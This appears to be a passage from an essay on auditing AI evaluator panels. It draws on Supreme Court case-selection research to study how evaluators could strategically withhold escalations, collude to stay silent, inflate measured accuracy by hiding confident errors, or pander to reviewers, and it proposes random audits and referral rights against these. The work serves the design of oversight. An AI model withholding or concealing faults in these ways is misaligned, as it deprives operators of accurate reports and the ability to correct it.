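| Panel | Cases escalated per 1,000 | Share of escalated cases that are bad | Share of the rest that are bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere | 125 | 64% | 2.3% |
| Withholds half of the bad cases it would have escalated | 85 | 47% | 6.6% |
| Sincere, with a stricter threshold | 85 | 71% | 4.4% |
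| Sincere, but notices only 40% of bad cases | 85 | 47% | 6.6% |
| Sincere, but only 4.7% of cases are bad | 85 | 44% | 1.0% |

The stricter panel in the third row escalates 60% of bad cases and 2.8% of good ones. Its escalation rate is exactly the same as the withholding panel's, so an outsider cannot tell from the rate alone whether a panel is acting strategically.

An outsider who also knows what the reviewer found can rule out a stricter threshold if the share of escalated cases that are bad has fallen. Raising the threshold would increase that share, because the panel drops its weakest cases first. Withholding lowers it by removing bad cases and leaving the false alarms.

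The last two rows are harder to rule out. If the system under evaluation has improved and produces fewer than half as many bad outputs, the panel will escalate 85 cases, of which 44% are bad. The withholding panel produces almost the same result, with 47% bad, and an outsider would need about 4,000 escalated cases of each kind to tell the two percentages apart reliably. The unescalated cases differ much more. They are the cleanest in the table when the system has improved and tied for the worst when the panel is withholding. An outsider can therefore distinguish the two explanations quickly only by checking some unescalated cases, for example through random audits.

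Even an audit would not distinguish the second row from the fourth, because a panel that deliberately holds back half of the faults it finds has the same values in every column as a panel that has become worse at noticing faults. To tell them apart, an outsider needs to know how individual evaluators voted and under what conditions.

### Why escalated cases are a biased sample

Escalated cases, which outsiders know most about, are a poor guide to the whole system. George Priest and Benjamin Klein explained in 1984 why this is true of trials. When the law and the facts clearly favour one side, the parties usually settle, so the disputes that reach a verdict are mostly close ones. If the law then shifts in favour of plaintiffs, different disputes become the close ones that go to trial, and plaintiffs may win about as often as before.

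If a panel escalates its closest calls, its overturn rate can stay the same even as the panel improves. Suppose a reviewer overturns the panel's provisional verdict in half of the escalated cases. If the evaluators get better, they will settle more cases with confidence and escalate those that still divide them. The reviewer may overturn half of those too, which would leave the overturn rate at 50%.

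Comparisons between courts have the same problem. Kastellec and Lax note that federal appeals courts reversed about 30% of the rulings they reviewed in published decisions over the twentieth century, half the Supreme Court's rate of 60%. The justices may be more inclined to reverse, but it is more likely that they choose cases in order to reverse them, while appeals judges hear many routine ones. Because the justices select their cases this way, the 60% rate doesn't mean that lower courts are usually wrong.

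To find out how much case selection can mislead researchers, Kastellec and Lax built a simulation in which they knew the correct rulings. They took appeals court cases about police searches and gave each fact, such as the search of a home, a fixed weight in the Supreme Court's reasoning. They used these weights to generate the correct ruling in 12,610 cases. They then simulated a researcher who sees only 300 cases, 40% chosen by the Court under some selection rule and the rest drawn at random. The researcher estimates the weights from those 300 and predicts the rulings in all the others. They repeated this 1,000 times for each selection rule.

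With purely random selection, the predictions were wrong in about 19% of the unheard cases, because the model's rulings included an element of chance. The error rate was similar, at 18%, when the Court picked close cases. It rose to about 30% when the Court picked anomalous cases, in which the ruling went against what the facts suggested, and to 53% when it picked only anomalous liberal rulings. A researcher who ignored the data and guessed "conservative" every time would have been wrong in only 25% of the unheard cases.

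The estimated weights of individual facts were also wrong. In the full set of cases, a search in a home was about 40 percentage points less likely to be lawful. In the samples with anomalous cases, the typical estimate was 3.5 points *more* likely. The selection rules that produced the most misleading weights also tended to produce the most precise-looking ones. Because these samples were mostly random, the bias was milder than it would be on a docket the Court had chosen entirely itself.

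Close cases did distort the share of liberal rulings. It was about a quarter in the full set but 11 points higher in samples with extra close cases, although the Court had not favoured either side. An outsider comparing how often two panels rule "unsafe" on escalated cases could likewise conclude that one is stricter when the two only escalate different mixes of cases.

Selection can also exaggerate disagreement. Beim and Rader (2024), in *Setting the Supreme Court's Policy Agenda*, studied 119 legal questions on which appeals courts had given conflicting answers. The Court was more likely to take up the questions that divided Democratic from Republican appointees, and the justices then divided over them too. The rulings that reach the public therefore probably make judges look more partisan than they are in their work as a whole. If an AI panel escalates cases whenever its members disagree,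 the escalated cases will, by design, overstate how often they disagree.

### Accuracy on reviewed cases only

Researchers in machine learning call a version of this the selective labels problem. The usual example is bail, where a court can observe whether a defendant returns for trial only if the judge releases them, so the data have outcomes only for the people judges chose to release. When an AI panel refers cases to a reviewer, the reviewer's finding is the label, so cases that nobody escalates have no label.

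Suppose a panel gives a provisional verdict on 1,000 cases. It is right on 98% of the 800 easy ones, 80% of the 150 harder ones and half of the 50 hardest, so its overall accuracy is about 93%. If it escalates only the 50 hardest cases, the operator will measure 50% accuracy on those cases. If it also escalates the 150 harder ones, the operator will measure 72.5%. The panel will seem much more accurate, although its verdicts are the same.

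Evaluators could exploit this to look more accurate. Of the 200 verdicts that the panel escalated in the second version, the reviewer would overturn 55. If the evaluators could identify 25 of those in advance and not escalate them, the measured accuracy would rise to 83%, because those errors would now be among the unescalated verdicts, which nobody checks.

The gap also affects training, because an operator who retrains evaluators on the reviewer's findings will have many examples of doubtful cases and very few of confident mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch's results suggest that other models often repeat those mistakes, so disagreement on the panel would seldom bring them to the reviewer's attention.

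### What random assignment and replacements can show

Random assignment lets an outsider learn about the unescalated cases without reviewing any of them. Suppose an operator randomly assigns each incoming case to one of two panels until each has 1,000. The first panel escalates 250 cases, and the reviewer finds that 85 are bad. The second escalates 100, of which 50 are bad. Because the assignment was random, both panels should have received about the same number of bad cases. The second panel has therefore left roughly 35 more bad cases unescalated than the first, with a margin of error of about 22.

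This shows that the second panel is missing more, but it could just have a higher threshold. To look for strategy, the operator should also assign the evaluators at random, so that each serves with different colleagues. Suppose that an evaluator votes to escalate 60% of disputed posts when its colleagues usually rule its way and 40% when they usually don't. A fixed threshold can't explain the difference. If the evaluator voted before seeing any of its colleagues' reasons for that case, those reasons can't have affected its assessment of the post.

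The Supreme Court doesn't provide such an experiment, because all nine justices normally sit on every case. The nearest substitute is a change of membership, as when the justice who distrusted the Burger Court began blocking petitions about illegally obtained evidence. Lazarus thought the "balance of fear" over Justice O'Connor's vote was leading the Court to store up major issues until someone retired. If he was right, the Court should grant a burst of petitions on long-avoided questions after a retirement.

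A burst of that kind would also occur if the new justice liked to hear such cases. A change in the votes of the justices who stayed is better evidence. Even then, lawyers may bring different petitions once the Court's membership changes, so the researcher has to compare cases that are alike in everything but the date.

The small number of justices is a harder problem to solve. When one retires, eight remain. If six of the eight then shift in the direction that the strategic view predicts, that is weak evidence, because eight coin tosses would produce six or more heads about 14% of the time. The eight also responded to the same appointment and the same news, so their shifts are not really eight separate pieces of evidence. Thousands of votes help to measure how each justice behaved, but they don't help much in working out how justices in general behave, because they come from the same few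 people.

Repeated tests on AI panels avoid part of this difficulty, but a panel of five copies of one model provides evidence about only one voter. A thousand trials could establish how that model responds to a hostile colleague, but not whether other models do the same.

### Votes and dissents on the record

Most of these comparisons require individual votes. Justice Hugo Black, who joined the Court in 1937, proposed publishing every vote on every case, and Justice William O. Douglas supported him. According to McDonald, they could not persuade enough of their colleagues, so they began noting their own dissents when the Court refused to hear an important case. Such dissents appeared in about seven cases a term in the 1940s and about 22 a term in the 1950s. Under Chief Justice Burger, the justices issued roughly 500 such dissents in a single term. The practice faded in the 1990s and has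 revived since about 2010.

Most losing votes for a hearing remain secret. Lawyers have almost no way of knowing whether an issue attracted any interest at the Court, according to SCOTUSblog's *What you can learn from opinions regarding the denial of certiorari*. Frankfurter warned in 1950 that one justice's public dissent from a denial does not mean the other eight voted against review.

The Rule of Four creates one exception when three justices announce that they would have granted a petition that failed. A failed petition had at most three votes, so outsiders can infer that none of the other six justices voted to grant it. This happened in June 2025 in *Snope v. Brown*, a challenge to Maryland's ban on certain semiautomatic rifles. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Declines Review of Decision Upholding Constitutionality of Maryland's "Assault Weapons" Ban* records that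 Justices Samuel Alito, Gorsuch and Thomas would have heard the case.

The lack of a fourth vote to hear the case was puzzling. In a statement on the denial, Justice Brett Kavanaugh (2025) called the lower court's ruling "questionable" and noted that several other appeals courts were considering the issue. Dorf on Law's *SCOTUS Cert Denial in AR-15 Case Underscores Perversity of Second Amendment Doctrine* (2025) raises the question of why he did not join the other three, since as an appeals judge he had dissented from a decision upholding a similar ban in Washington, DC.

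He may have been waiting for more courts to weigh in, one of the ordinary reasons on Frankfurter's list, or he may have doubted that there were five votes to strike down the ban. A year later, the Court agreed to hear challenges to similar bans in Connecticut and in Cook County, Illinois, according to Duke Center for Firearms Law's *Cert Alert* (2026). Either motive would lead a justice to wait and then vote for a hearing, so the later grants don't settle which it was. They do show that it would have been wrong to read the denial as a lack of interest in the question. His motive is unclear even though this denial is unusually well documented, with all nine votes known and a signed statement from the justice who could have changed the result.

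Dissents can also change votes before the Court announces anything. The clerk who told Perry that people would ask why two liberal justices had not joined a pair of moderates also said that a clerk can easily recommend leaving a "hot potato" alone as long as nobody is dissenting. Once a justice circulates a dissent, the clerk explained, that justice's likely allies would probably have to go along with it.

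Justice Stevens accepted that draft dissents sometimes persuade enough colleagues to get a case heard, but he objected to publishing the ones that failed. In a 1978 opinion, he called them "potentially misleading" because the majority almost never answers them, so an outsider hears only one side. His example was a dissent in which Justice Blackmun hoped that the Court had not passed over a tax case because it was "devoid of glamour and emotion." Stevens replied that he had never seen a colleague consider glamour, and that the lack of any conflict among the appeals courts was reason enough to deny review. He also thought that the justices spoke more frankly if their votes stayed private.

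A dissent reveals the most about a case when it comes from someone who seldom dissents. Justices Brennan and Marshall dissented whenever the Court declined to hear a death penalty case, so their dissents revealed little about any particular one. Perry's informants said the two pushed much harder on some of these cases than on others, but nobody could have told which ones from the fact that they dissented.

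The reasons justices give for not hearing a case are less useful than their votes. According to Perry, a justice who fears the outcome may tell colleagues that the facts of the case are too messy, because that argument is more likely to persuade them. The facts may really be messy, so the argument can be true without being the motive. The reasons AI evaluators give for not escalating a case are also weak evidence of their motives.

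An AI panel could adopt a form of dissent with little extra work. An evaluator that votes to escalate a case and loses could send the outside reviewer a short note explaining what the others passed over. The reviewer could look for patterns across these notes, such as an evaluator that usually votes to escalate a certain kind of fault but doesn't when a particular colleague made the mistake. It would not have to rule on each note, since that would let any single evaluator force an escalation.

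Notes of this kind appear only if at least one evaluator votes to escalate. In the earlier example of five moderators, the two that favored a hearing did not vote to escalate, so there would be no dissent to read. There would also be no dissent if all five had missed the same fault.

In the repeated game in the section on collusion, evaluators can keep up a pact of silence only if each can tell when the other has reported it. Showing every vote to the whole panel, as Black wanted the Court to do for the public, would give them that information. An operator can avoid this by recording each vote and dissent for the outside reviewer and hiding them from the other evaluators.

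## What review from above can do about withheld cases

An outside reviewer can check what a panel left alone by opening some of those cases, but it has to choose which ones, since reading them all would make the panel pointless. The Supreme Court has the same problem with the federal appeals courts, which decide far more cases than it can hear. In this comparison, the AI panel corresponds to an appeals court and the outside reviewer to the Supreme Court.

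### What the higher court sees

*Strategic Auditing in a Political Hierarchy* (Cameron, Segal and Songer, 2000) models this as a game between a lower court and a higher court, which must decide whether to admit evidence from a police search. Each court would exclude the evidence if the search was more intrusive than that court's limit. In the main version of the game, the lower court is more liberal, so its limit is lower. The two courts agree about very mild and very intrusive searches but disagree about those in between.

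The lower court learns every fact, but the higher court at first sees only the decision and the facts anyone can check, such as whether the police searched a home or a car and whether they had a warrant. Whether the police had good grounds for suspicion is harder to judge, and the higher court can find out only by hearing the case, which takes time and effort. The lower court can exploit this by excluding evidence from a search in the disputed range, because without hearing the case, the higher court can't tell that decision from one about a search both courts would condemn.

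What the higher court should do depends on the decision and on the visible facts:

- If the liberal lower court admits the evidence, the higher court leaves the decision alone. A search mild enough for the liberal court is mild enough for the conservative one. Cameron and colleagues compare this to Nixon going to China, which was persuasive because he was a known anti-communist.
- If the lower court excludes the evidence and the visible facts already show a very intrusive search, the higher court also leaves the decision alone, because it would probably agree.
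- If the lower court excludes the evidence and the visible facts are ambiguous, the higher court reviews the decision at random.

The higher court has to review such decisions at random because neither always reviewing them nor never reviewing them is stable. If it reviewed every one, the lower court would stop defying it, and the reviews would be wasted. If it reviewed none, the lower court would rule as it preferred.

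The right rate leaves the lower court indifferent. Suppose an outcome it dislikes costs the lower court 1, and a reversal costs it a further ε in embarrassment. Admitting the evidence against its own view costs it 1 for certain. Excluding it costs 1 + ε if the higher court reviews the case and nothing otherwise. With a review probability of *r*, the two are equal when

*r*(1 + ε) = 1, or equivalently *r* = 1/(1 + ε).

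In the paper's worked example, ε is 1/2, so the higher court reviews two-thirds of these decisions. The lower court still often defies it. For one set of visible facts, the lower court excludes the evidence in 58% of the cases where it would prefer to exclude it and the higher court would prefer to admit it. The higher court cannot do better, because it reviews a case only when the review is worth the effort, and it would have no reason to review a court that always obeyed.

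An operator of an AI panel can avoid this problem by fixing the audit rate in advance and keeping to it even when audits find nothing. In the same example, a fixed rate just above two-thirds would remove the lower court's reason to defy the higher court.

The Nixon principle is useful for AI panels too. If a moderation panel is known to favour leaving posts up, its decisions to remove posts need little checking, while the posts it leaves up without escalating need more. But the operator has to be right about which way the panel leans, or it will exempt the decisions it should check.

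### Does the Supreme Court audit this way?

Cameron and colleagues tested their predictions on 273 search cases appealed to the Supreme Court between 1972 and 1986, when the Court was more conservative about searches than most appeals courts. When the appeals court had admitted the evidence, the estimated chance that the Supreme Court would review the case was close to zero, rising to about 15% for the most intrusive searches. When a liberal judge had written an opinion excluding the evidence, the chance was about 50% however intrusive the search. When a more conservative judge had written an opinion excluding it, the chance was about 50% for milder searches and 18% for more intrusive ones.

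This is the predicted pattern, but the largest contrast may have another explanation. When a federal court excludes evidence, the government is usually the losing side, and the Supreme Court grants the government's petitions far more often than anyone else's. The statistical tests did not account for who filed the petition. The drop from 50% to 18% is harder to explain this way, but it falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance.

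Later research supports the idea that the source of a decision matters. Black and Owens (2012), in *Consider the Source (and the Message)*, examined 358 petitions from 1986 to 1993 and found that justices were less likely to review a decision they disliked if it came from judges who usually shared their views.

### How often to check

The same reasoning shows how often a reviewer needs to check cases the panel did not escalate. Suppose an evaluator gains 1 each time it withholds a case and loses 20 if the reviewer catches it. If the reviewer checks a share *c* of the unescalated cases, the evaluator's average gain from withholding is 1 − 20*c*. This is negative when *c* is above 5%, so checking more than that should deter the evaluator. If a check also cancels the gain, the threshold is 1/21, or 4.8%, which is Cameron and colleagues' formula with ε equal to 20.

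| Situation | Share of silent cases the reviewer must exceed |
|---|---|
| Loss of 20, and every check finds the fault | 5% |
| The reviewer notices only half of the faults | 10% |
| Five evaluators share the loss of 20 equally | 25% |
| Loss of 2 | 50% |

The third row shows why individual votes matter. If the operator can blame only the panel as a whole, each evaluator risks a loss of 4, and the reviewer has to check five times as many cases.

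The audit must also cover every kind of case, because in the game between the two courts, the lower court follows its own preferences whenever the visible facts of a case make it not worth reviewing. A reviewer can concentrate on suspicious cases but should also check some of the others.

Epps and Ortman (2018) propose in *The Lottery Docket* that the Supreme Court hear perhaps 20 to 40 cases a year drawn at random from the appeals courts' final judgments, in addition to the cases it chooses. At present, appeals judges deciding a routine case know that the Supreme Court will almost certainly not review it. Under the lottery, the chance of review would still be small, but any final judgment could be drawn.

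Epps and Ortman worry that the justices might approve the lottery cases without seriously considering them. Human reviewers could easily do the same with the cases an AI panel doesn't escalate, most of which will be harmless. An operator could test for this by adding a few cases with known faults.

### What can a model lose?

It is hard to know what the figure of 20 would mean even for a human judge. Epps and Ortman cite evidence that appeals judges do not much mind being reversed. Judge Richard Posner called their aversion to reversal "fairly unimportant", since most reversals reflect differences in philosophy or policy rather than incompetence. Another judge said that only sloppy analysis or missing an important case would be embarrassing. Epps and Ortman therefore suspect that a reversal in a routine case would bother a judge more, but they have no direct evidence.

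An AI evaluator has no professional reputation to protect. If it cares about the outcome, a reversal by the reviewer only cancels what it gained by withholding the case. This makes ε zero in the formula, so the reviewer would have to check every silent case.

The operator can create a larger loss through training by subtracting 20 from the evaluator's reward whenever an audit finds a withheld case. This can work even if the evaluator doesn't know about the penalty. If audits are frequent enough, withholding earns less reward on average, and training should make it rarer. But training may also reward withholding that the audits miss. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, an August 2026 essay for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Anderson warns that adding another AI grader does not remove this pressure. If bad behaviour still earns a high reward, models may learn to do it more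 subtly or collude to hide it.

Warning the evaluator in its prompt takes less work but is less dependable. The judges tested by Gupta and colleagues responded to notices about consequences, but not in the way that weighing those consequences would predict. The notices also concerned consequences for another model, so the results are weak evidence of how an evaluator would respond to a threat against itself.

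Replacing an evaluator that withholds cases works even if the threat of replacement does not change its behavior. Suppose an evaluator withholds 10 bad cases a week and the reviewer checks 5% of silent cases. The chance of catching at least one withheld case is 40% in the first week and 87% within four weeks. The replacement has to be a model that behaves differently, since another copy of the same model would probably withhold the same cases.

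### How many cases an audit needs

An audit can also measure how many bad cases the panel fails to escalate. If a share *b* of the unescalated cases are bad, the chance that *n* randomly chosen ones include no bad case is (1 − *b*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *b* times *n* is about 3. So if an audit of *n* cases finds no bad ones, the operator can be 95% confident that the bad share is below about 3/*n*. With 300 cases, that limit is 1%. If one of the 300 is bad, the limit rises to about 1.6%.

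These figures assume that the reviewer recognises every bad case. If it misses half of them, the limit for a clean audit doubles to 6/*n*. This is a serious concern if the reviewer is another AI model, because it may share the panel's blind spots.

Deterrence depends on the share of silent cases the reviewer checks, while measurement depends mainly on the number checked, so an audit can do one well and the other poorly.

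| Silent cases | Checked | Audit rate | Limit on the bad share if the audit finds nothing | Loss needed to deter withholding, if the gain is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50 | 5% | 6% | 20 |
| 100,000 | 300 | 0.3% | 1% | 333 |
| 100,000 | 5,000 | 5% | 0.06% | 20 |

Checking 50 cases on a small panel may deter withholding, but it reveals little about how common withholding is. Checking 300 on a large panel gives a useful estimate of how common it is, though any particular withheld case is very unlikely to be checked. If the large panel withheld only 20 very serious cases, the audit would have about a 6% chance of finding at least one of them.

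Random audits help whichever view is right, because they provide an estimate of how many bad cases the panel did not escalate, whatever its reason. They can deter strategic withholding and collusion if the evaluators have something to lose. They cannot deter honest mistakes, but they can reveal that the threshold for escalation is too high and supply examples for correcting it. Auditing 5% of unescalated cases adds 50 reviews per 1,000.

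### When one evaluator can call in the reviewer

Random audits don't use what the evaluators know. An operator could instead let any panel member refer a case to the outside reviewer, much as an appeals judge can draw the Supreme Court's attention by writing a dissent.

Beim, Hirsch and Kastellec's *Whistleblowing and Compliance in the Judicial Hierarchy* adds such a dissenter to the game between the two courts. The dissenter knows the facts and objects only when the higher court would reverse the decision. The threat of a dissent can make the majority comply without anyone having to dissent. But beyond a certain point, more dissents make the majority comply less, even though each is justified.

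For example, suppose a review takes 4 units of effort and, on the same scale, correcting a serious error has a benefit of 10 and correcting a minor one has a benefit of 1. If an evaluator refers only serious errors, the benefit of reviewing each referral exceeds the effort. If it refers three minor errors for every serious one, the average benefit is (10 + 3)/4 = 3.25, which is less than the effort of a review. A reviewer who cannot tell serious referrals from minor ones in advance will ignore them all, and the panel can then safely withhold serious cases. In the formal game, the reviewer's response weakens gradually rather than stopping all at once.

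Even a dissenter whose preferences match the higher court's objects too often. It decides after the majority has acted, when each dissent looks worthwhile, and ignores how that dissent makes later ones less credible. AI evaluators may be especially prone to this because a referral takes them almost no effort. An operator could give each evaluator a monthly quota of referrals, which would make it save them for serious cases. Asking evaluators to rate each fault's severity might also help, unless they exaggerate to get a review.

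Who dissents also matters. *Judicial dissents from ideological allies in lower court cases are more likely to lead to en banc review* (Beim, 2015) summarises a study of requests for a full appeals court to rehear a case that three of its judges had decided. Full courts rehear only about 1% of cases. When a judge dissented, the chance of a rehearing was 3% if the dissenter was an ideological opponent of the majority and 17% if the dissenter was an ally. Allies may object only to worse decisions, or the other judges may take their objections more seriously. Either way, a reviewer should pay particular attention when an evaluator assigned to defend free expression asks to remove a post.

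A right to refer cases is most useful against collusion, because a single member that isn't colluding can refer the case. It also helps against shared errors if at least one evaluator notices the error. It helps less against defensive non-escalation when every evaluator that favors a ruling holds back because it might lose, unless they expect the outside reviewer to be more likely than their colleagues to agree with them. As with a one-vote escalation rule, the main drawback is unnecessary reviews.

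### Does a mixed panel look harder?

*Left, Right, and Center* (Spitzer and Talley 2011) offers another reason to put judges who disagree on the same panel. In its formal model, three judges have seen some evidence, and any of them can spend time looking for more and share it with the others. The majority decides, so the middle judge controls the outcome.

A liberal judge with two more conservative colleagues has a strong reason to look for new facts when the middle judge leans against the liberal outcome, because those facts might change the middle judge's mind. If the middle judge already leans towards the liberal outcome, the liberal judge has little reason to look and may even prefer not to know, since new facts could only put that outcome at risk. On a panel of three like-minded judges, perhaps none will find the search worth the effort.

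Mixed panels do behave differently. Spitzer and Talley cite a study of 170 cases in which a federal appeals court reviewed government agencies. When the judges' politics conflicted with the agency's, single-party panels deferred to the agency 33% of the time and mixed panels 62%. The majority on a mixed panel may have feared a dissent or wanted to stay on good terms with a colleague, so the difference does not show that mixed panels look for more evidence.

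The judges in this theory have different preferences. AI models from different developers may have the same goals and differ only in the mistakes they make, so mixing them would not necessarily give any evaluator a reason to investigate more closely. Giving evaluators opposing roles and the tools to search logs or rerun code would come closer to what Spitzer and Talley describe, but opposing roles also create the conditions for defensive non-escalation.

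The case for mixing developers rests instead on the risk that similar models fail together. Anderson recommends that a monitor always be a different model from the one it watches, ideally from a different family. Using a different model is already common practice, but using a different family is rarer. Anderson argues that when one copy of a model starts to misbehave in a particular setting, other copies in that setting are likely to do the same.

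This is sensible advice, but it draws on security incidents rather than tests of panels. A mixed panel may still miss many of the same faults, because Rao and Callison-Burch often found models from different developers repeating one system's confident errors. Mixing models also offers limited protection against collusion. Most of Cahyono's pairs went back to waiving the rule after a different model replaced one agent and the reward continued.

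Mixing model families therefore mainly addresses the problem described by the non-strategic view, and only partly. It may require the operator to include a weaker model. It also combines models with very different thresholds, which makes it harder to know what it means when a panel doesn't escalate a case.

### How quick corrections can backfire

A reviewer short of time may be tempted to overrule suspicious decisions without reading the case. The Supreme Court sometimes does something similar by reversing a lower court without full briefs or a hearing. *Reviewing fast or slow*, by Hirsch, Kastellec and Taboni, examines what happens when the higher court has this option and does not know whether the lower court shares its views.

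The threat of a quick reversal makes a lower court with different views comply more. But it can also make a lower court that agrees with the higher court "pander", meaning it gives the ruling that looks right to the higher court even though both courts would reject it if they knew the facts. The Nixon principle then fails. A conservative higher court can no longer assume that a conservative ruling from a liberal court is correct, because the liberal court may have been avoiding a reversal.

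An AI panel could have the same problem. Suppose an evaluator correctly leaves alone harmless posts that contain an alarming word, but a keyword filter overrules 10% of those decisions, with a penalty of 20 each. The average penalty for leaving such a post alone is 2. If the penalty for escalating it unnecessarily is only 1, an honest evaluator should escalate it. If a careful audit instead checks 5% of silent cases and wrongly faults 1% of the harmless ones it checks, the same penalty of 20 averages only 0.01 per harmless post left alone, so the honest evaluator has little reason to change its behaviour.

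Raising the penalty does not reliably solve this. Hirsch and colleagues show that it deters lower courts that disagree with the higher court, but also gives those that agree more reason to fear being penalised. In one of their examples, pandering first rises and then falls as the penalty grows. The option of quick reversal benefits the higher court when full review takes enough effort, but can leave it worse off when full review takes little effort. Hirsch and colleagues suggest that the higher court might benefit from rules limiting its use of quick reversals. An operator could adopt such a rule and penalise an evaluator only after someone has read the whole case.

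### What publishing votes would cost

Publishing each evaluator's votes would let outsiders test the strategic and non-strategic views. But if the votes ended up in evaluators' training data or prompts, evaluators could forecast one another's rulings more accurately, and strategic voting requires such forecasts. They could also see who had reported whom, which would make a pact of silence easier to enforce.

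Publication can also weaken a panel's authority. According to The Loop's *The dilemma of dissent*, which draws on research into international human rights courts, a public dissent makes it harder to tell the losing side that the law required the result, even when the threat of a dissent has improved the judgment. A user whose post was removed by three votes to two might likewise doubt that the rules required the removal. An operator could instead publish only regular totals for each model, but the public would then have to trust the outside reviewer to notice any pattern in the individual votes.
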